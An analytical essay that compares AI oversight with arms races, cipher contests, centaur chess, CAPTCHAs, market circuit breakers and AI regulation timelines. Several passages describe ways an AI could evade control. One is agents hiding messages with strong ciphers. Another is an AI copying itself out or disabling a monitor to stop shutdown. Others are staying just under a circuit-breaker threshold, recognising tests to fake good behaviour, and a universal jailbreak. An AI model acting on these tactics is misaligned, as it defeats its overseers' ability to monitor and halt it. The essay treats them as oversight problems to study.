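In *End of the Arms Race* (1987), the Federation of American Scientists reprinted a study by the political scientist Samuel Huntington and listed three ways the nuclear race might end: war, arms control or petering out. Researchers have tried to settle by counting how often arms races end in war.

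*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) became wars, compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

The result depends on what counts as an arms race and what counts as a dispute. Wallace estimated how fast each country's military spending was growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates, intending the index to be high only when both countries were arming quickly. But it can also be high when one is arming extremely fast and the other only moderately. He counted disputes by pairs of countries, so a war of three countries against two counts as six cases. Many of his pairs came from the two world wars.

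Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both choices and repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He merged the pairs that belonged to the same conflict and counted a buildup only if each country's spending had grown by about 8 per cent a year or more over the previous three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a buildup became wars, and about 77 per cent of the wars did not follow one.

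Later work partly returned to Wallace's view. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation whichever measure or set of disputes she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. For example, two countries that hate each other may both arm and fight without the arms causing the war.

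Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but that it created distrust and left less room for diplomacy. It seems fair to treat an arms race as a warning sign, but less safe to say how much of the danger it creates.

Anyone who counts AI failures will face the same problem that arises with pairs. If one flaw in a popular model causes trouble at a hundred companies, the flaw could count as one failure of oversight or a hundred.

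### Codes and code-breakers

For most of history, a good code was safe only until someone found its weakness. The Vigenère cipher dates from the sixteenth century and was considered unbreakable, but Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski separately worked out how to break it in the nineteenth. Polish mathematicians first broke the German military's Enigma machine in 1932. The Germans made it more complicated, and British and Polish code-breakers built machines to keep up.

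Computers eventually gave code-makers the advantage. A modern cipher uses a key, a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. Each extra digit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the defender's. The US government's 1977 standard had keys of 56 digits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. The standard's 2001 replacement uses keys of at least 128 digits. A computer that could try every 56-digit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-digit key.

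Defenders won this race by finding a problem that was far harder for attackers than for defenders, rather than by working harder than attackers every year. The gap was so large that even very large improvements in computing made little difference. This is the most hopeful of the three precedents for anyone who wants oversight to last indefinitely.

Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers are secure, though decades of attempts have failed to break them. A large quantum computer could break some of the methods used to exchange keys, and the US standards agency published replacements in 2024. Attackers can also record messages now and wait for a computer that can decrypt them. Strong encryption has not ended the contest, because attackers can still steal keys or exploit mistakes in the software.

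Overseers are also not obviously the defenders here. Encryption favours whoever wants to hide information, and overseers usually want to read it. If two AI agents agreed on a strong cipher, their overseers would be in the code-breakers' position. Overseers could block messages they cannot read, but they would have to notice the messages first. However, overseers can use the same mathematics to protect their records and to make shutdown orders that an AI system cannot forge.

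### Could oversight be sufficient?

In nuclear deterrence, a country could reach a point where it had enough missiles, because a rival's cities do not become harder to destroy when the rival builds more missiles. If oversight had such a point, overseers could reach it and stop worrying about how capable AI systems became. But overseers usually face a harder problem, because the AI systems they are trying to understand keep improving.

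Some kinds of checking do not seem to need to improve as the thing being checked becomes more sophisticated. A small computer program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever the proof's author is. If people could state everything they wanted from an AI system as formally, oversight might be a solved problem. They cannot do this for most things they care about, such as whether a piece of advice is honest.

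A reliable way to shut systems down is another candidate, because a power switch does not need to be as intelligent as the machine it controls. But Wiener's and Good's doubts about the off switch still apply, and people would also need access to every copy of the system.

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses, the one technology that threatened to make a second strike fail, rather than trying to stop all military progress. Overseers could similarly focus mainly on the abilities that would let an AI prevent its own shutdown, such as copying itself to outside computers or disabling a monitor. This would be a much smaller task than keeping up with AI in general. It might not stay small, though, because general programming skill helps with both, and it would be hard to remove these abilities without damaging that skill.

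### Where the comparison breaks down

Britain and Germany were building the same kind of ship, so each could count the other's fleet and aim for a ratio. Human oversight and AI capability have no common unit of measurement. A regulator that doubles its staff may not be twice as able to supervise a model, and nobody knows what the equivalent of Tirpitz's two-to-three ratio would be.

The rivals also faced similar limits. Germany fell back because its government had to raise taxes from people who did not want to pay them. An AI developer has a budget too, but it does not have to persuade taxpayers, and if more capable models bring in more money, it can use that money to develop the next ones.

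Warships and missiles took years to build and were hard to hide, which helps explain why the limits in New START outlasted its inspections. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that checks had largely stopped by 2023, yet both countries said they were still observing the limits, and the State Department's last estimate was that Russia had not significantly exceeded them. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but there is nothing comparable to photograph when an AI model has an ability that it does not display in tests. A developer can also copy a model in far less time than it takes to build a submarine.

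Deterrence also depended on human fears. Soviet and American leaders wanted their cities and families to survive, and each side knew this about the other. An AI system might not care whether people shut it down, so the threat of shutdown might not deter it. If it did care, it might have a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

Bargaining with AI models would be difficult for a related reason. Jervis points out that even leaders of states cannot bind their successors. Developers replace their models every few months, and a promise from one model would be little evidence of how the next would behave. Developers can make agreements and keep them, so any treaty in this race would probably have to be with them.

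## What happened when people competed with improving machines

The military races had people on both sides, but in chess, website security and financial markets, one side relied on human skill or a human institution while the other kept improving through computing. Chess players eventually had almost nothing to add to a computer's moves. Website owners came to rely less on puzzles that only people could solve and more on how visitors behaved. Stock exchanges programmed their own computers to stop trading when prices moved too fast.

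### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ (Naughton, *Kasparov*). Kasparov wrote that such matches held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because computers went so quickly from too weak to too strong (quoted in Juul, 2010, *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*).

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the players' results against each other. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, studied tournament players with an average rating slightly above 1,800, who used engines (chess programs) with an average rating of 3,155. Human and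 engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but with a gap that wide, a person playing against an engine would be expected to score about one point in every 2,400 games.

A year after his defeat, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult an engine during the game. The engine would calculate tactics while the person supplied long-term judgement. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of these human-computer teams, or "centaurs". Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the engines seem to have removed much of his advantage.

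Freestyle chess went further and allowed any combination of people and computers. In an online tournament in June 2005, two Hydra machines with special chess hardware failed to reach the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Two New England amateurs, profiled in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), won the tournament. A forum post from the time, *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, gives their ratings as 1685 and 1389 and reports that they beat a grandmaster and his strong partner in the final.

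In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov attributed the amateurs' success to their skill at making three computers analyze the right positions deeply. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is not much evidence for this. A team running Hydra's hardware won the next event, and the developer of another leading engine came second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Good hardware and knowledge of engines may have mattered as much as the process.

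The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested the claim on a larger scale in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later engine to judge the moves. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's choices. On two measures of average error, however, they did slightly worse than the computers. Some of the computers had more time to think than the freestyle teams, which may have improved the computers' results. The freestyle group also probably included some computers playing without human help.

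### How long the human partner helped

The best evidence for teams of humans and machines comes from those four years. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that they outperformed both the best humans and the best machines during that period. Their advantage may have begun earlier, but the advanced chess matches from 1998 onwards cannot show whether a team would have beaten an engine alone, because they set assisted grandmasters against each other.

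The end of the advantage is even harder to date. *The Rise and Fall* puts it at about 2013, though this is a weak source for a precise date. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, February 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that for years engines had been too strong for the partnership to make sense. He explained that the human's job had usually been to decide which program to trust when two disagreed, and that a program now did this as well.

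People may have remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion, one contributor argues that a person can find a mistake in a published opening and steer an opponent into it. Sceptics reply that the person would do better to buy more computing power and play the engine's moves unchanged.

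Part of this disagreement is about what it means to help. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes doing better than the unaided person from doing better than whichever partner is stronger. If an 1,800-rated player performs at 3,100 with an engine's help, the person has gained 1,300 points. But if the engine alone would perform at 3,155, the person lowers the team's performance by 55 points.

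They also point out that a person working with a much stronger machine has far more chances to spoil a good choice than to repair a bad one. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 98 of 100 positions, and its human partner overrides it in ten of the 100 without being able to tell which two moves are wrong. On average, the partner will override 9.8 good moves and 0.2 bad ones.

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one could end up in a similar position. The situation differs if the agent may be misaligned, because the person might then need to stop an action that serves the agent's purposes extremely well. Centaur chess never tested this, because a chess engine and its human partner both play to win.

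Computer chess still involved some human skill. Krakowski and colleagues followed 112 people across ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and engine tournaments, in which people choose and tune the engines but do not make the moves. In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. This effect largely disappeared in centaur and engine games, and draws rose from 39 per cent of ordinary games to 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games.

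Some people were still consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well they played chess. The main analysis included only 122 engine games. Centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) also played other centaurs, so the results show who worked well with an engine, but not whether the engine would have done better alone.

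Choosing between machines may not remain a human job either. Shoresh built simulated teams from a program that imitates human chess players and a much stronger engine, and found that the teams had a high potential to outperform their members. He then trained a network with no chess expertise to recognise which partner had the advantage in a given position, and it outperformed the expert.

This history is worrying for AI oversight because useful human contributions quickly became a source of errors. People can still check that a chess engine's moves are legal, as they could with Wiener's checkers machine, but only because the rules of chess are complete and the whole board is visible. The rules for an AI agent are vague, and people may be unable to see much of what it does.

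### Telling people from programs

CAPTCHAs are tests that websites use to let people through and keep programs out. The 2003 paper *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, by Luis von Ahn and three colleagues, proposed building these tests from problems that AI researchers had not yet solved. A test would keep a website secure until someone wrote a program that could pass it, and that program would be an advance in AI.

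The earliest CAPTCHAs required people to type distorted letters. By 2014, programs could read such text with more than 99 per cent accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Designers moved on to photographs in which the user had to pick out an object, then to sliding puzzle pieces and small games. The 2023 study had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with the best that other researchers had reported for programs.

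| Type of test | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| Images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Sliding puzzle (Geetest) | 28–30 seconds | no figure | 5.3 seconds | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the people and the programs did not take the tests under the same conditions. For distorted text, the researchers had to estimate human accuracy from how often people shown the same test agreed on the answer. Overall agreement rose from 65 to 85 per cent when the researchers ignored differences in capitalisation, so the lowest figure in the table probably understates human accuracy. The programs were still more accurate on every type of test with figures for both.

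*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) compared a program with a human subject on image tests in the same setting and found no significant difference in how many challenges each needed. The comparison apparently included only one person, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier figures.

### Why harder tests hurt people more

Harder tests did not restore people's earlier advantage. On hCAPTCHA's difficult setting, people took longer and their accuracy fell from 81.4 to 70.6 per cent. In a text test, partly covering the letters and adding another character reduced agreement among people's answers from 93 to 73 per cent, even when differences in capitalisation were ignored. The difficulty setting made almost no difference to people's accuracy on reCAPTCHA's images.

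Extra distortion makes a test harder for both people and programs at first. Developers can then train new programs on the distortion, but people's eyesight and patience change little from year to year. Suppose 90 per cent of people and 10 per cent of programs pass a test. A harder version that passes 70 per cent of people and 5 per cent of programs shuts out more than a fifth of the people who used to get in. If 10 per cent of programs can pass the harder version a year later, it still shuts out those people but blocks no more programs than the original test did.

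Searles and colleagues also found that older people took longer to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds with each year of age, which would make a 70-year-old about 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started quit before finishing, even though the researchers were paying them.

Websites therefore began to rely on other signals. Google's reCAPTCHA often asks only for a click and analyses the visitor's behaviour, and most participants in the study never saw its picture test. It appeared on 68 of the 200 popular websites the researchers inspected. Another 12 showed no test but had CAPTCHA code in their pages. These checks annoy people less, but they involve more surveillance, and earlier researchers had reported a program that passed the click test every time.

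AI evaluators face a similar problem when models become too capable for their tests or learn to recognise them. If evaluators test how a model behaves instead of what it can do, a capable model may be able to imitate good behaviour too. But evaluators have some advantages over website owners. Their tests do not have to be easy for the public, and they can sometimes examine the model itself, while website owners can observe only what a visitor does. However, website owners can tolerate fairly frequent failures because they can delete fake accounts, and some failures of AI oversight would be much harder to undo.

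### Five seconds in Chicago

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a trillion-dollar fall in the US stock market reversed within 36 minutes, according to Exegy, a company that sells market technology. Automated trading had made the market so fast that prices could collapse before anyone understood why. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price steadied and soon began to recover. The pause was too short for a committee to act, but it gave other traders' programs time to submit new orders.

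Exchanges already had a circuit breaker that would halt trading across the whole market, but prices had not fallen far enough to trigger it. Five weeks after the crash, the New York Stock Exchange began testing circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. In May 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, approved a system that kept each share's price within a moving band.

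People set a circuit breaker's limit in advance and a computer applies it at the speed of the market, so trading can stop before anyone knows why prices are falling. This partly answers Wiener's worry that human criticism would come after the damage, because trading is paused while people work out what happened.

### Eleven years for an audit trail

Regulators also wanted to reconstruct what had happened, which took far longer. According to *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, by the law firm WilmerHale, the SEC concluded that its data systems were "outdated and inadequate" for such an automated market. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, it proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that would follow every order from creation to execution or cancellation.

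The SEC voted for the rule on 11 July 2012, according to Domina and Samardzija's *SEC Adopts Rule to Require Consolidated Audit Trail for Markets*. It left the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, to write the detailed plan. They submitted one in September 2014 and replaced it five months later, according to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). The SEC approved the plan in November 2016. The exchanges and FINRA chose a contractor in January 2017, and in February 2019 they decided to replace it.

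Firms joined the audit trail in phases, and the last small brokers had until 13 December 2021 to join, more than eleven and a half years after the proposal. The SEC was still granting temporary exemptions in 2022 and 2023, and it didn't approve a new way of paying for the system until September 2023.

Noticing the problem accounted for almost none of the delay in responding. The finished system would not stop a crash, because firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report some of the data. It is still useful, because people need a record to find out whether they set the automatic limits correctly. An AI developer that halted a suspicious agent without keeping good logs would have similar trouble judging whether its own limits were right.

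### Kane's cycle

The economist Edward Kane described regulation as a repeating cycle, which he called the regulatory dialectic. A regulator imposes a rule, firms find a way around it, and the regulator responds with another rule, which the firms try to avoid. For example, US regulators long capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When market rates rose in the 1970s, banks competed by offering gifts, and money-market funds, which the caps didn't cover, offered savers higher rates. Congress began to phase out the caps in 1980. Kane argued that regulated firms generally adapt faster than their regulators.

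CAPTCHAs went through a similar cycle several times because getting past them was profitable every day. Trading firms have probably tried less hard to get around circuit breakers because the breakers rarely take effect and the exchanges' own computers enforce them. A firm also has little to gain from dodging a halt that may protect it from its own faulty program.

If the same pattern holds for AI, overseers should expect the most avoidance where a limit gets in the way every day. A rule that delays each new model gives developers a constant reason to look for exceptions, whether it comes from legislation or a company's own safety team, while an emergency halt gives them less reason. Kane's firms avoided rules on purpose, but AI training can produce avoidance that nobody chose.

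### Could AI have circuit breakers?

The circuit breaker looks the most useful of these responses for AI oversight, because it does not depend on people remaining better than machines at anything. A developer could automatically suspend an agent that spends too much money, starts too many copies of itself or contacts an unfamiliar computer. People would then have time to examine what it was doing.

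Automated trading is easier to oversee than AI would be. A share price is a single public number, and every trade on an exchange passes through the exchange's computers. No comparable number shows whether an AI agent is becoming dangerous, and developers can control the computers that run their own models but cannot halt copies running elsewhere. Exchanges could also cancel more than 20,000 of the flash crash's most absurd trades after the market had closed, whereas a developer cannot undo the theft of a secret.

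An AI agent may work around the limits set for it. If it knows it will be suspended for copying 1,000 files in an hour, it could copy 999 every hour for a month. Its overseers would then need a person or another AI system to review the whole month. Falling share prices don't adjust this way to avoid a circuit breaker, although traders might sell sooner if they expect one.

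## How fast AI and institutions move, and whether the gap can be measured

The chase formula needs two numbers, the pace of AI and the response time of its overseers. Researchers estimate the pace by testing models, and official records give dates for most legislative actions. Estimates of pace have improved a lot in the past few years, but they are least reliable for the newest models, which overseers most need to understand.

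### Time horizons

In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers wanted such a measure because models tended to master each benchmark, or standard test, soon after its release, and nobody could compare their scores with scores on the harder test that replaced it. METR pooled three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and used human working time as a common scale of difficulty.

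METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50 per cent horizon.

A stricter success rate gives a much shorter horizon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, inferred from other test scores that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model should have a 50 per cent horizon of about 40 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about six. Those figures imply that b is about 0.73, which would put the 99 per cent horizon at under five minutes, though the curve is not trustworthy that far from the middle. The shorter horizons matter most to an employer who needs reliable work, but the 50 per cent horizon is a better guide to what a thief could do with a hundred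 tries.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50 per cent horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, with faster growth since 2024. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later corrected a modelling choice and cut some recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are close to four months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies a doubling time of a little over four months.

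A model that can finish a two-hour task is not obviously twice as good as one that can finish a one-hour task, though Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" every seven months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, but when METR looked at nine other benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, it found rates of improvement broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling.

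### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty so that the difference between them predicts the model's result, much as a difference in Elo ratings predicts a chess score. Researchers can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch put the recent trend at about 14 points a year, close to the 15 used in the example of the chase.

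A point on the index has no meaning outside the scale, so the index is better for judging whether progress has sped up than how much more work overseers have to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

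AI speeding up its own development, or recursive self-improvement, is more worrying for overseers than a one-off improvement in method. Overseers could adjust to the new, steady pace that follows a one-off improvement, but recursive self-improvement could keep raising the pace. It is hard to tell from public test scores which is happening, because the scores don't show how developers do their research.

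### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

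The investigators held about 15 interviews and saw internal benchmark scores, figures for training compute (the computing power used to build models), staff numbers and records of how much Anthropic used its own AI. They also saw scores for three unreleased models that were more capable than any the public could use. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, in a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential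 RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase, and without its help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

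AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and it saw no clear shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit.

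Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to run.

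Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

### How much of the acceleration is real?

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made checking harder. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but the company under examination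 still decided what the public could see.

The measured tasks are also easy to check, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace since then look like an acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less finely tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

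In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports another reading, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord also arrived at about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding when he tested it against public data, but the results convinced him.

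The public evidence supports a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.4 reasonably well, and a doubling somewhat less well. The gap in the chase formula is the pace multiplied by the response time, so even at 1.4 times the old pace, an overseer that takes 24 months to respond would have to cut that to about 17 months to stop the gap from widening. At 1.9 times the old pace, it would have to respond in less than 13 months.

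### A threshold crossed while people were measuring it

Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI sped up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

Anthropic's attempts to tell whether it had reached that point were not reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The case relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", while METR's analysis of the private figures gave a factor of 1.97.

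That is just under 2. METR concluded in a second report that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later IPO filing that it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications.

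The acceleration began around October 2025, and the first independent estimate of it appeared 13 months later. Anthropic had the data, the expertise and a threshold chosen in advance, so most institutions would probably have taken longer.

### The pacing problem

People have complained about this kind of delay for at least a century. In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the period in which customs and laws have not yet adjusted to new material conditions. David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

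The lawyer Gary Marchant and his co-editors Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert brought much of this work together in a 2011 book subtitled *The Pacing Problem*. They worried that legislation is slow and that technology can outgrow existing laws. A legislature that acts quickly can make the second problem worse if it writes detailed rules for a product that soon disappears.

Lyria Bennett Moses, another legal scholar, has questioned whether speed is the difficulty. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argued that new technology causes legal problems by making existing law uncertain, making a rule cover too much or too little, or removing the reason for a rule. A fast technology may cause none of these problems if the law is general enough. For example, a law against fraud already applies to a fraudulent email written by an AI system.

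An institution's response time in AI oversight is the time it takes to notice a change in capability, interpret what it means, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. Each of these four steps can fail while the others work well. For example, Anthropic has noticed that it crossed its threshold but is still interpreting the result, while a regulator may have clear rules but too few engineers to enforce them.

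### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by law. It passed through these stages:

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with no specific rules for general-purpose models | 0 |
| December 2022 | Member states agree a position that covers general-purpose AI | 19 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its own position, with duties for developers of foundation models | 26 |
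| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
| December 2027 | Main duties begin for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 87 |

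The response time for frontier models is better counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than over the full 63 months, because few people in 2021 foresaw how important general-purpose models would become. Legislators had already noticed general-purpose AI by then, and the member states agreed their position within a week of the release. Interpreting the technology and agreeing on what to require took another year, and the formal decision took about eight months more. Two years then passed before the Commission could fine a developer, which brings the total to 44 months.

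Enforcement was therefore the longest step. Some of that time was useful because developers needed to know what the rules meant in practice. The code of practice that explained them did not appear until July 2025. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk duties slipped further. They were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025, with the necessary technical standards running late, the Commission proposed postponing them, and the postponement became law about eight months later, in July 2026. The EU can evidently legislate on AI within a year when enough people want it, although in this case the legislation delayed existing duties.

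### Six doublings

Enforcement against general-purpose models began 24 months after the Act entered into force. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would double six times in that period, growing by a factor of 64. If the best model could manage a 15-minute task when the Act entered into force, the best model at the start of enforcement could manage a 16-hour one.

| Doubling time | Growth in horizon over 12 months | Growth over 24 months |
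|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 300 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Someone planning in 2024 from the seven-month trend would have expected 11-fold growth and could have been wrong by a factor of six, even though the trend was well established.

California took almost as long with a simpler law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and the governor vetoed it in September. In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which the governor signed that September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, almost 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

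Whether a law becomes less adequate as AI models' time horizons grow, and by how much, depends on what it regulates. Although a 16-hour horizon is 64 times as long as a 15-minute one, California's duty to report incidents should work about as well for a model with either horizon, provided that the developer notices the incident.

A technical threshold goes out of date much faster. The EU Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. But Bengio and colleagues found that the advances of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. A threshold based on training compute could therefore miss some important improvements. The Commission can update the threshold without a new act of Parliament, but someone first has to notice that it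 needs updating.

Specialist institutions respond far more quickly than legislatures, but they still run into obstacles. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round all the relevant safeguards on one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI was unable to test the final version properly and so could not establish whether the fix worked. The field was also moving too fast for the annual international safety report by Bengio and colleagues, who began publishing shorter updates between editions in October 2025.

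### Running out of tests

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish them. In early 2025, leading models correctly answered about 5 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields. By October they answered about 25 per cent. Bengio and colleagues reported that scores on FrontierMath, a collection of mathematical problems that take experts hours or days, rose from 10 to 25 per cent over the same period. Epoch declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

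When a benchmark saturates, progress can appear to slow just when overseers most need to measure it. A model that goes from 97 to 98 per cent may have improved far more than one that goes from 30 to 60 per cent, but the scores would not show this.

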